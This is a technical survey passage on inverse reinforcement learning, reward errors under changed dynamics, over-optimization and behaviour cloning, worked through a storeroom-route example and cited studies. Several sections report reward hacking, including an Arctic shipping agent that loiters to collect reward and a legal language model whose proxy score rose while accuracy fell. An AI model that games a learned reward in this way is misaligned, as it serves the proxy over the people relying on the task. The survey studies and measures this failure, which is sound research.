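Resets make the most difference. A larger network does not help, so the original network probably did not fail because it was too small to represent the reward. Even the best result leaves a good deal of error, and the measurements come from states that the learner visited, where the reward should be most accurate.

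The repaired rewards could still be slow to learn from, so Sapora and colleagues added a potential-shaping term. They used an evolutionary search to find a term that helped new policies improve quickly. The term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it cancels under any dynamics. Policies retrained with it matched or exceeded the expert for Hopper and Humanoid. The shaped reward also outperformed cloning and the unshaped reward when the experimenters replaced 5% of actions with random ones or altered the robots' limbs. The search needs thousands of retraining runs, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute.

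### Constant offsets and early endings

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cT to the return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so demonstrations provide no information about c. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive c gives it an incentive to prolong the episode, and a negative c gives it an incentive to finish quickly. This effect is called *termination bias*, though some papers use that term only for negative c and call the effect of positive c *survival bias*.

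In the storeroom's source environment, every episode visits four cells, so the offset is invisible. Suppose a method gets every reward right, including the storeroom's −10, except that it subtracts 4 from each:

- Corridor route: −5 − 5 − 5 + 6 = −9.
- Storeroom route: −14 + 6 = −8.

The robot goes through the storeroom because that route is two cells shorter and so incurs the offset two fewer times. The regret is 7 even though the inferred reward has the correct difference between every pair of cells.

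Some imitation methods build an offset into their reward formulas. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that implementations usually give zero reward after an episode ends, often without anyone choosing that value. One popular formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so continuing is better than stopping. Another, log D, is always negative, so the agent may end the episode as soon as it can.

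Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back from 2 to 1 once before reaching the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which no demonstration contains. The positive formula turns these into rewards of about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the demonstrated path returns about 1.8 and the path with the loop about 2.4, so the learner earns more by looping even though the discriminator classifies the step back as not the demonstrator's.

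In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests for this bias. In one, every step earns +1 and the agent should keep going. In the other, every step earns -1 and the agent should stop at once. They ran three implementations of Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert on the first test but did worse than random on the second. The third failed the first test but succeeded on the second. A good score on an ordinary benchmark may therefore mean only that the implementation's bias happens to suit the task.

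Researchers disagree about whether letting the reward take either sign is enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that such rewards are unbiased and can overcome both tendencies. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert. Learners then often end episodes early to escape the penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore mark the ended state with its own feature and learn its reward from the demonstrations, as for any other state. This helps only if the demonstrations contain information about when to stop.

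Features that stay constant during a voyage, such as the ship's size, add a fixed offset to a linear reward at every step. This offset can affect the policy in Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' model, because a voyage ends at its destination and a shorter route therefore collects the offset fewer times. Their proof that such features cannot affect the policy relies on the offset adding the same total to every option, which is true if all voyages last equally long. Their results also suggest that the features matter, since the linear model predicted the ships' moves less well without them.

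### Overvalued and undervalued states

An agent seeks out overvalued states and avoids undervalued ones, and where the inferred reward is nearly flat, it has no guidance about where to go. Overvaluing a state can do more harm than undervaluing it. Suppose the storeroom's true reward were −1 and the inferred reward −10, the reverse of the original mistake. The robot would take the corridor and get 7 when it could have had 9, a regret of 2. As long as the demonstrated route remains open and its own reward is right, undervaluing the alternatives loses at most the improvement they would have brought, whereas the harm from overvaluing a state can be arbitrarily large.

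Undervaluation is more serious when the learner can't take the demonstrated route. In another test by Freire and colleagues, an expert starts at the root of a branching tree and always walks to the best endpoint. The learner starts on the other branch and must choose between two endpoints that the expert never approached. The demonstrations don't show which is better, so a reward that rates both low doesn't help the learner choose.

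Longer training can help distinguish a flat reward from one that overvalues a state. An agent trained on a flat reward may eventually find the goal by chance and improve, whereas an agent drawn to an overvalued state may do worse the longer it trains.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) documents a case where the learned reward is flat across unvisited states. In the paper's first task, a point has five steps to reach a goal at the centre of a plane, and the algorithms receive four demonstrations that together form an X. AIRL's reward was high along the arms of the X and uniformly low between them, whereas a useful reward would rise towards the goal from every direction.

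BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It improves a policy under the current reward, measures how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and traces that error back through the policy update to adjust the reward. The policy explores between adjustments, so the reward also has to guide it from states outside the demonstrations. The resulting reward was bowl-shaped, with its best value near the goal.

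The experimenters then trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. After five million steps, the squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the AIRL reward. The three AIRL runs varied widely, with a standard error of 0.78. Maximum-entropy IRL with an exactly computed normalizing term scored 0.36, also with a large spread, which suggests that adversarial training is not the only cause of the weakness. When the AIRL policy trained for 15 million steps, the squared distance fell to 0.08. The AIRL reward peaked in roughly the right place but did little to guide the agent there.

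A second task used a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has to reach a point in space within 20 steps. The algorithms learned from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, and the experimenters enlarged the cube for the tests. The second set of tests excluded the original region, so every start and goal was new. The experimenters trained a new policy on the frozen reward from each of the two IRL methods but did not train the cloned policy further. The table shows success rates.

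| Test | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| Cube of 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Cube of 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.25 m, new region only | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| 0.40 m, new region only | 100% | 88% | 52% |
| 0.55 m, new region only | 78% | 34% | 39% |

Under small and medium shifts, the AIRL reward did better than cloning by up to 38 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared under the largest shift. Part of the advantage may come from extra practice, since the new policies, unlike the clone, trained in the test setting. Success rates alone also cannot show whether the AIRL reward was flat or misleading at the far goals.

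Another method learns separate guidance for regions where the inferred reward is flat. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) learns a function that measures how far a state is from expert behaviour, and adds it to the inferred reward to steer the agent back during exploration.

The Arctic shipping study is an example of the misleading case. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used 3,186 voyages by 202 ships between 2016 and 2024. They froze each inferred reward, trained a new agent on it, and measured how often the agent reached the destination on voyages by ships outside the training data. With the linear maximum-entropy reward, the success rate rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as training continued. An agent choosing moves at random succeeded 8.9% of the time. The trained agent had learned to loiter in favourable waters, which earned more reward than arriving and ending the episode.

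### Whether AIRL rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues reported good transfer for AIRL rewards, but later results were mixed. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) tested AIRL in a maze whose dividing wall had moved and on an Ant robot with two legs disabled. In the maze, a policy trained on the AIRL reward scored −8.07, compared with −4.98 for one trained on the true reward. On the disabled Ant, the scores were 176 with the AIRL reward and 433 with the true reward.

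Those AIRL rewards depended on the state alone. When Qureshi and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well, the scores dropped to −19.28 and 46. This fits the example of the parcel robot on the wet ramp, where rewards attached to actions reflected the old dynamics. But a reward that ignores actions cannot penalize them, for instance for using large forces, and the Ant sometimes flipped over as a result. Their own method, which keeps the action in the reward and discourages the policy from following the demonstrations too narrowly, scored −7.01 and 348.

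*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends AIRL, arguing that several papers that criticized it, including *OPIRL*, had weakened it by training the learner with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the return. According to the paper's derivation, the inferred reward then includes the extra term γα E[log π(a′ | s′)], where α is the weight of the bonus and the average is over the next state and action. This term depends on the source policy, and through it on the source dynamics, so it is wrong in the target environment.

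They recommend inferring the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and using SAC only to train the new policy. They tested this in three pairs of mazes and on two altered Ants, with five runs each. Policies trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly.

Their theoretical defence is weaker. They argue that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if the matrix P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P contains the transition probabilities in the source environment under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same condition as a theorem. The storeroom is a counterexample. If the robot stays at the goal once it arrives, every cell leads to the goal and the matrix has the required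 rank, but with the door shut the storeroom's reward could still be anything. Zhang and colleagues reach the conclusion that the ambiguity is constant only by setting the difference between the two rewards to zero, which is the difference their proof was supposed to determine. Even recovery up to a constant would not be enough if episodes can end early.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues moved walls and altered agents' bodies, while Szot and colleagues moved the starts and goals, in the hardest case far beyond the demonstrated region. Good results in one kind of test do not contradict bad results in the other. Implementation also affects results. In the Arctic study, agents trained on the state-only reward g from standard AIRL reached their destinations 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a variant that used the discriminator's output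 directly as the reward.

Newer papers also report rewards that can train a policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the best or nearly the best final performance in most of its maze and kitchen-robot tasks. For two harder manipulation tasks, it checks only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This is a weaker test because a reward can rank existing trajectories correctly and still overvalue a state that none of them visits.

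How well a method predicts the demonstrator is also a poor guide to whether its reward transfers. In the Arctic study, new agents using the reward from the reward-learning method that best predicted the ships' next moves reached their destinations only 35% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. The linear reward led new agents to loiter, but it produced the most realistic routes when used with its own planning procedure. AIRL's routes under the same kind of planning were at least 12 times too long.

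## How planning steers towards errors in the reward

An error in the inferred reward does no harm in states the agent never visits, but planning tends to steer the agent towards states where the reward is overestimated. The planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return, without distinguishing whether that return is high because the policy is good or because the inferred reward along it is too high.

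### The regret decomposition

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return in the target environment, and π̂ the policy with the highest predicted return there. J(π; r) is again the expected return of π under r, now with the target dynamics. The regret is J(π*; r) − J(π̂; r). Adding and subtracting the predicted returns of both policies gives

regret = { J(π*; r) − J(π*; r̂) } + { J(π̂; r̂) − J(π̂; r) } − { J(π̂; r̂) − J(π*; r̂) }.

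In order, the braces contain the *underestimate* of the best policy's return, the *overestimate* of the planned policy's return, and the *predicted margin* by which the planned policy appears to beat the best one. The margin cannot be negative, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. Leaving it out gives a bound:

regret ≤ underestimate along π* + overestimate along π̂.

In the storeroom example, the best policy takes the corridor and the planned policy takes the storeroom.

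- Underestimate along the corridor: 7 − 7 = 0.
- Overestimate along the storeroom route: 9 − 0 = 9.
- Predicted margin: 9 − 7 = 2.

The regret is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, as before, and the bound is 9. The storeroom route is really 7 worse than the corridor, so an overestimate of less than 7 would not have changed the plan.

The formula also gives the regret of 2 for the reverse mistake, in which the storeroom's true reward is −1 but the inferred reward is −10. The underestimate along the storeroom route is 9, the overestimate along the corridor is 0, and the margin is 7.

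Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a more general version of the formula above for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. Their version also allows for errors about the dynamics. It reduces to the formula above if the dynamics are known and only the reward is wrong.

Jin and colleagues distinguish underestimating the best policy from overestimating the planned one. The best policy depends only on the true reward and the target environment, so it is unrelated to the errors in r̂. If those errors average to zero in every state, so does the underestimate. The planned policy does depend on the errors, because the planner chose it for its high predicted reward. The overestimate therefore tends to be positive even when the errors are unbiased. They also show that subtracting a large enough penalty for uncertainty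 removes the overestimate from the bound.

### Why accuracy on the demonstrations is not enough

Written out in full, the overestimate is the sum over states and actions of

(occupancy of π̂ in the target environment) × (r̂ − r).

A test on the demonstrations instead weights each error by how often the demonstrator visited that state in the source environment. Suppose one state accounts for a thousandth of the demonstrator's visits, and the inferred reward is 9 too high there and exact everywhere else. The average error per visit is 0.009, which would pass almost any test. But if the planned policy goes through that state once per episode, the inferred reward overestimates the policy's return by 9. The storeroom's error has no weight in the average, because the demonstrator never went there.

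A small average error limits the overestimate if the planned policy's occupancy is nowhere more than C times the demonstrator's. The overestimate is then at most C times the total absolute reward error under the demonstrator's occupancy. No finite C satisfies this condition in the storeroom. Many results about learning from recorded data assume such a limit on occupancy, but Jin and colleagues point out that it often fails in practice.

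*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that large errors can also be harmless if they are the same for every option. In the decomposition, an equal overestimate along the best policy, which counts as a negative underestimate, then cancels the overestimate along the planned policy. The harm depends on how the errors differ between the policies being compared, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

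### More routes to choose from

Now suppose the target environment has N new routes instead of one. Each is worth 0, like the storeroom route. The inferred reward's errors in predicting the new routes' returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The corridor is worth 7, and its prediction is correct.

A new route looks better than the corridor if its error is above 7, or 1.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.04. The chance that at least one of N routes looks better is therefore 1 − 0.96^N. The returns in the table are averages for the route the planner picks.

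| New routes | Chance that one looks better than the corridor | Predicted return of the plan | True return of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 34% | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 98% | 10.0 | 0.1 |

The last row has more predictions than the first, so there are more chances for one of them to be far too high, even though the individual predictions are no worse. A planner can easily have as many options as in the last row, since a building with ten junctions and two exits at each has 1,024 routes.

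A new route is more likely to look better than the corridor when the errors are more spread out. With a standard deviation of 2, a single new route looks better only 0.02% of the time, but with 8 it does so 19% of the time. The routes with the least evidence are therefore the most likely to be chosen by mistake. Jin and colleagues show the same effect in a one-step choice where each option's estimate is the average of its recorded rewards. An option can have the highest estimate just because it has very few records.

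Assuming that the errors average zero is also optimistic. The fitting methods' defaults can systematically overvalue unvisited states, as a weight of 0 did for the storeroom. If the errors averaged +2, the chance of a mistake with ten new routes would rise from 34% to 67%.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from business planning, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen project is worse on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

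The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the decision maker then picks the best option more often. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is picked 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22, which overstated how much the disappointment shrinks, and they corrected it in 2007.

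Disappointment is the overestimate of reward along the planned policy, while regret is how much better the best available policy would have been. With three equally good options, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero. In the storeroom example, the disappointment is 9 and the regret is 7. With 100 new routes, the disappointment averages 9.9 and the regret averages 6.9.

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior belief about how the true values vary, which moves extreme estimates towards the prior mean. Suppose a designer believes that new routes are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The errors have the same standard deviation, so the adjustment halves every prediction, and a new route now needs a raw prediction above 14 to beat the corridor. With 100 new routes, the chance of a mistake falls from 98% to about 2%.

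The result depends heavily on the prior. A designer who believed that new routes were typically worth 7, like the corridor, would halve each prediction's distance from 7 instead. Any route that looked better than the corridor would still look better, so the chance of a mistake would stay at 98%. The designer cannot tell from the demonstrations which prior is right.

### Correlated errors

The table is for independent errors, but inferred rewards often have the same error in several places. If all the new routes have the same kind of floor and the method gives that floor the wrong weight, its predictions for all of them will be wrong in the same direction. With perfectly correlated errors, the chance of a mistake is 4% however many routes there are, because they all share one error. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two routes, the chance is 21% for ten routes and 51% for 100.

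Correlation between the errors therefore makes mistakes less frequent in this example, but harder to detect and escape. When the shared error is large, many bad routes look good at once. A planner that drops its first choice after a warning will probably switch to another route with the same error. Close agreement between the predictions isn't evidence that they are right, because they share that error.

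Routes in a real building share cells, so their errors partly overlap. A building with 1,024 routes gives the planner fewer than 1,024 independent chances to go wrong. If the corridor has the same error as the new routes, the error cancels when the planner compares them.

### Why a stronger planner can do worse

A more thorough search never finds a worse plan when the reward is correct, but it may find a larger error when the reward is incorrect. Suppose there are 100 new routes, and a weak planner looks at the corridor and only ten of the others. It makes a mistake 34% of the time and gets an average true return of 4.7, while a planner that looks at all 100 averages 0.1.

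Planners also differ in how strictly they follow their predictions. One kind picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(β × predicted return). At β = 0 it is equally likely to pick any route, and as β grows, its probability of picking the route with the highest predicted return approaches 1. The storeroom example can be extended with a third route, through a loading bay, with a return of −10 that the inferred reward predicts correctly.

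| β | Corridor | Storeroom | Loading bay | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 8.8 | 0.8 |

At first, optimization mostly removes the loading bay, which is the worst route under both rewards, so the true return rises. After that, only the corridor and the storeroom remain, and the inferred reward ranks them in the wrong order. The predicted return keeps rising towards 9 while the true return falls towards 0. Without the loading bay, the true return would fall from the start.

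This rise and fall is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancies, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is higher the further it lies in that direction. If the true and inferred rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and follows the inferred reward at first improves both returns. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the inferred return may lower the true one.

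The angle compares rewards only by how they distinguish between possible policies. If the only options are the corridor and the storeroom, the two rewards are 180 degrees apart, even though the inferred reward is correct in four out of five cells.

Karwowski and colleagues ran many experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, to measure how common this pattern is. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as true, and mixed the two in different proportions to make incorrect rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that many incorrect rewards do not produce this pattern. The figure does not estimate how often IRL fails, because these rewards were not inferred from demonstrations.

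*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler kind of optimization, in which a language model writes n responses and the one with the highest learned reward is kept. The paper proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the average true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as n grows.

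### What early stopping can achieve

If the true return rises before it falls, stopping optimization at the peak avoids the fall, but the peak is hard to find without knowing the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for someone who knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the inferred one. At each step of optimization, the rule divides the gain in predicted return by the distance the policy has moved in occupancy space. It stops when

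gain ÷ distance < sin θ × (length of r̂),

where the length also ignores any part of the reward that cannot distinguish between policies. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the angle would start to fall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst reward within the angle, and the actual true reward would often have kept rising.

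The guarantee no longer holds if θ is too small. This is a serious problem in a changed environment, because the angle depends on which policies are possible there. Once the storeroom door opens, the angle could be 0 or 180 degrees, and we cannot tell which from the demonstrations.

Khalaf and colleagues find the stopping point by scoring a sample of responses with both the learned reward and a trusted one, then calculating where the true reward stops improving. In a synthetic test, they made the two rewards disagree only on the 5% of responses with the highest learned scores. A suitably softened choice earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response, starting from around 50 candidates. For the robot, the equivalent would be having someone judge a sample of runs in the new building, including some through the storeroom.

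Early stopping can only choose among the policies the agent reaches while optimizing the inferred reward, so even perfect timing can miss better ones. In the table with the loading bay, the true return peaks at about 2.6, whereas always taking the corridor would earn 7. If the true return falls from the start, the best choice is not to optimize at all, which leaves the agent with the policy it started with.

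### The sign to look for

When a reward is over-optimized, predicted return usually rises while true return falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes this as a reward model's score that keeps improving while quality, as measured by separate tests or human judgement, eventually gets worse. Detecting over-optimization therefore requires a measure of performance that does not come from the inferred reward.

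*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example from a language model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward that stood in for whether the answer was correct. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

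The predicted return alone can't distinguish an error in the reward from a genuine shortcut. A prediction of 9 for the storeroom, against 7 for the demonstrated route, could come from either. Still, a predicted return far above any the demonstrator achieved is a good reason to check the states the plan relies on.

### Measured cases

Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) found a case where the usual sign would have given no warning. They trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it opened the wrong drawer and failed. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

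| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate rose steadily during training with Robometer, but that measure alone is incomplete. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the training had no net benefit. The problem persisted on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

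Robometer had looked accurate before the policy was trained. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. That average was high because the robot had made little progress in most of the failures, which made them easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, a mistake that became more common with training, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

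Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential weighting as in the table with the loading bay. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer attempts scored far above the many attempts that achieved nothing, so they became more common along with the successes. Similarly, the corridor and the storeroom both become more common at first, while the loading bay becomes less common.

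They used this rule to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one particular cube. The rule flagged one of three cube arrangements as risky. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase the error in the other two. The rule needs only a sample of the starting policy's behaviour, but someone has to know which kinds of failure to look for.

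Robometer is a general-purpose reward model, not a reward inferred from one demonstrator by IRL. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) studied a closer case in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted AIRL to language models, learned rewards from experts' worked solutions, and used those rewards to train the models. They observed that the learned reward could rise during training without any gain in test accuracy.

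The form of the reward strongly affected one model's results on school mathematics problems. With a reward for every token (a word or part of a word), the model answered 38.4% of test problems correctly, compared with 70.1% after only imitating the solutions. With a single reward at the end of each solution, it reached 85.8%. The low score with token rewards is not clear proof of over-optimization, because Fanconi and colleagues kept updating the reward during training, and they note that such detailed rewards can be harder to optimize reliably.

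The most systematic measurements come from language-model rewards fitted to comparisons, in which an annotator states which of two responses is better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of this data can support in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a large reward model as the true reward and generated 600 to 300,000 comparisons from it. They trained smaller models on these comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses.

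The highest true gain Aouad and colleagues could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In their theory, the amount of optimization the data can support, measured by how far the new policy diverges from the original, grows with log M. They liken the task to picking the largest of many normally distributed values from noisy evidence, which is close to the many-routes calculation.

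Their law does not directly apply to rewards fitted to demonstrations. An annotator can compare any two responses, including bad ones that no expert would write. In this study, the same language model produced both the compared responses and the final candidates, so more comparisons provided evidence about the kind of responses the optimizer would choose from. More demonstrations along the corridor would provide no evidence about the storeroom.

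## When copied policies lose less than planned ones

An agent that follows a cloned policy (a copier) never uses the inferred reward, so errors in that reward cannot affect its actions. When the storeroom door opens, the copier keeps to the corridor and earns 7, while the planner, which optimizes the inferred reward, earns 0. Whether copying is safer in other cases depends on where the environment has changed and how good the copy is.

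### Changes away from the copier's path

The probability that a policy π produces a given trajectory is the probability of the start state, multiplied at each step by

π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

A copier runs the same policy in the target environment as in the source. Suppose the target also has the same start states, and the same dynamics for every state and action that occur when the copier runs in the source. Then each trajectory the copier could produce in the source has the same probability in the target. These probabilities add up to 1, so the copier can't produce any other trajectory in the target. Its return is therefore the same in both environments under any reward function, including the true one, even if the true one is unknown.

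A planner has no such protection, because it computes a new policy for the target environment. A change anywhere it can reach can alter what it does, even if every demonstrated state is unchanged. When 100 worthless new routes opened in the earlier example, the planner's average true return fell to 0.1, while a copier would still have earned 7.

The condition covers everything the copied policy does, including its mistakes. Suppose the policy tries the storeroom door 2% of the time, although the demonstrator never did. While the door is shut, the attempt fails and the robot tries again without losing any return. Once the door is open, the robot enters the storeroom on those attempts, and its average return falls from 7 to 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 0 = 6.86. Measuring the policy's return in the source environment would not have revealed this mistake.

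When the copier's return stays the same, its regret rises by exactly as much as the best possible return does. In the storeroom example, the regret stays at 0, but it would rise to 2 if the storeroom's true reward were −1.

The regret decomposition also holds with the copied policy in place of the best one. Planning therefore beats copying only if the predicted gain over copying is larger than the extra overestimate, which is how much more the inferred reward overestimates the planned policy than the copied one. In the storeroom, the predicted gain is 2 and the extra overestimate is 9, so the planned policy earns 7 less true reward than the copied one. This comparison holds however the environment has changed, but it requires knowing the true reward.

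### Changes along the copier's path

If the road becomes icy, the copier's trajectories change too. The size of the effect depends on how much the dynamics differ in the states the copier visits. A standard measure of this difference is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of the next state. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Let δ be the average of this distance over the H steps of the copier's path in the source environment, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and R.

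Imagine running the copier in both environments side by side, from the same start state. As long as the two runs are in the same state, they can take the same action. Their random outcomes can then be paired so that the next states differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. The chance that the runs ever separate is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is Hδ. If they do separate, their returns differ by at most HR, because each step contributes at most R. Therefore

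| return in the source − return in the target | ≤ Hδ × HR = H²Rδ.

For example, suppose a car earns 1 per step for 100 steps, and ice adds a 0.1% chance per step of sliding into a ditch, where it earns nothing more. The bound is 100² × 1 × 0.001 = 10, but the actual loss is about 4.8. The bound is too high mainly because it counts the whole episode's reward as lost in every slide, when on average about half has already been earned. Counting only the steps left after a slide would roughly halve the bound.

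Such results are called simulation lemmas. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives one version that compares whole trajectories, as above, and another that adds up errors step by step. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon H. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance along the policy's path. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar result by writing the difference in return as a discounted sum of one-step errors.

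These bounds quickly become uninformative. If the chance of sliding were 2% per step, Hδ would be 2, more than any probability can be, and the bound would be 200 for a car that can earn only 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows the same problem in the classical discounted version, which vastly overestimates the effect of the one-step error once that error exceeds 1 − γ.

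A change that the copier never encounters adds nothing to δ, however drastic it is. Results for reward learners generally require stronger conditions. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a tight upper bound on how much a maximum causal entropy IRL learner loses when its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. The bound depends on the distance between the two environments' dynamics as a whole, so a newly opened door counts even if the demonstrated route is unchanged.

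### How cloning errors compound

A copied policy may differ from the demonstrator's. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the unfamiliar states that a learner reaches through its own errors from those it reaches because of disturbances or a wrong model of the dynamics. Disturbances and model errors remain a problem even when the imitation is perfect.

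The side-by-side argument also applies to copying errors. Suppose the copier chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states along the demonstrator's path. Their runs then separate with probability at most Hε, and the copier loses at most H²Rε. If the dynamics have also changed, the two rates add, so the demonstrator's return in the source exceeds the copier's return in the target by at most H²R(ε + δ), where δ is now an average along the demonstrator's path.

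The square of H appears because one mistake can take the copier to a state that no demonstration covers, where it may make more mistakes and never recover. If the copier has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note that the quadratic bound cannot be improved in general, even for tasks with only three states. The loss can be much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct.

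Foster and colleagues also show that compounding is less of a problem than this bound suggests when cloning maximizes the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and belongs to a finite set Π of candidates, each of which uses the same rule at every step. With n demonstrations, the loss is then at most about (range of total returns) × log|Π| / n, and does not otherwise depend on the horizon. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, regret did not grow with the horizon once they scaled the rewards to allow for longer episodes.

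That result assumes that the dynamics don't change and that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner only partially observes the state, the losses from cloning did depend strongly on the horizon. The paper compares this with the findings of Foster and colleagues and suggests that it happens mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and less because data is scarce.

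Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, are harder still. A copier almost never reproduces such an action exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where disturbances normally die out.

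The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner cannot distinguish using the data. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a smooth, deterministic policy that closely imitates the demonstrations destabilizes one of them. The result also applies to IRL if the learner cannot interact with the environment. It does not apply to a planner that knows the dynamics, because that planner could tell the environments apart.

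One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the robot chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out before observing the state again. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), an error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps when the policy picks each action from the current state, but by a factor at most of the order of (k + 1)^(H/k) with chunks of k actions. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, while (k + 1)^(H/k) is 121 with chunks of ten. A policy that picks each action from an earlier state achieves the same reduction.

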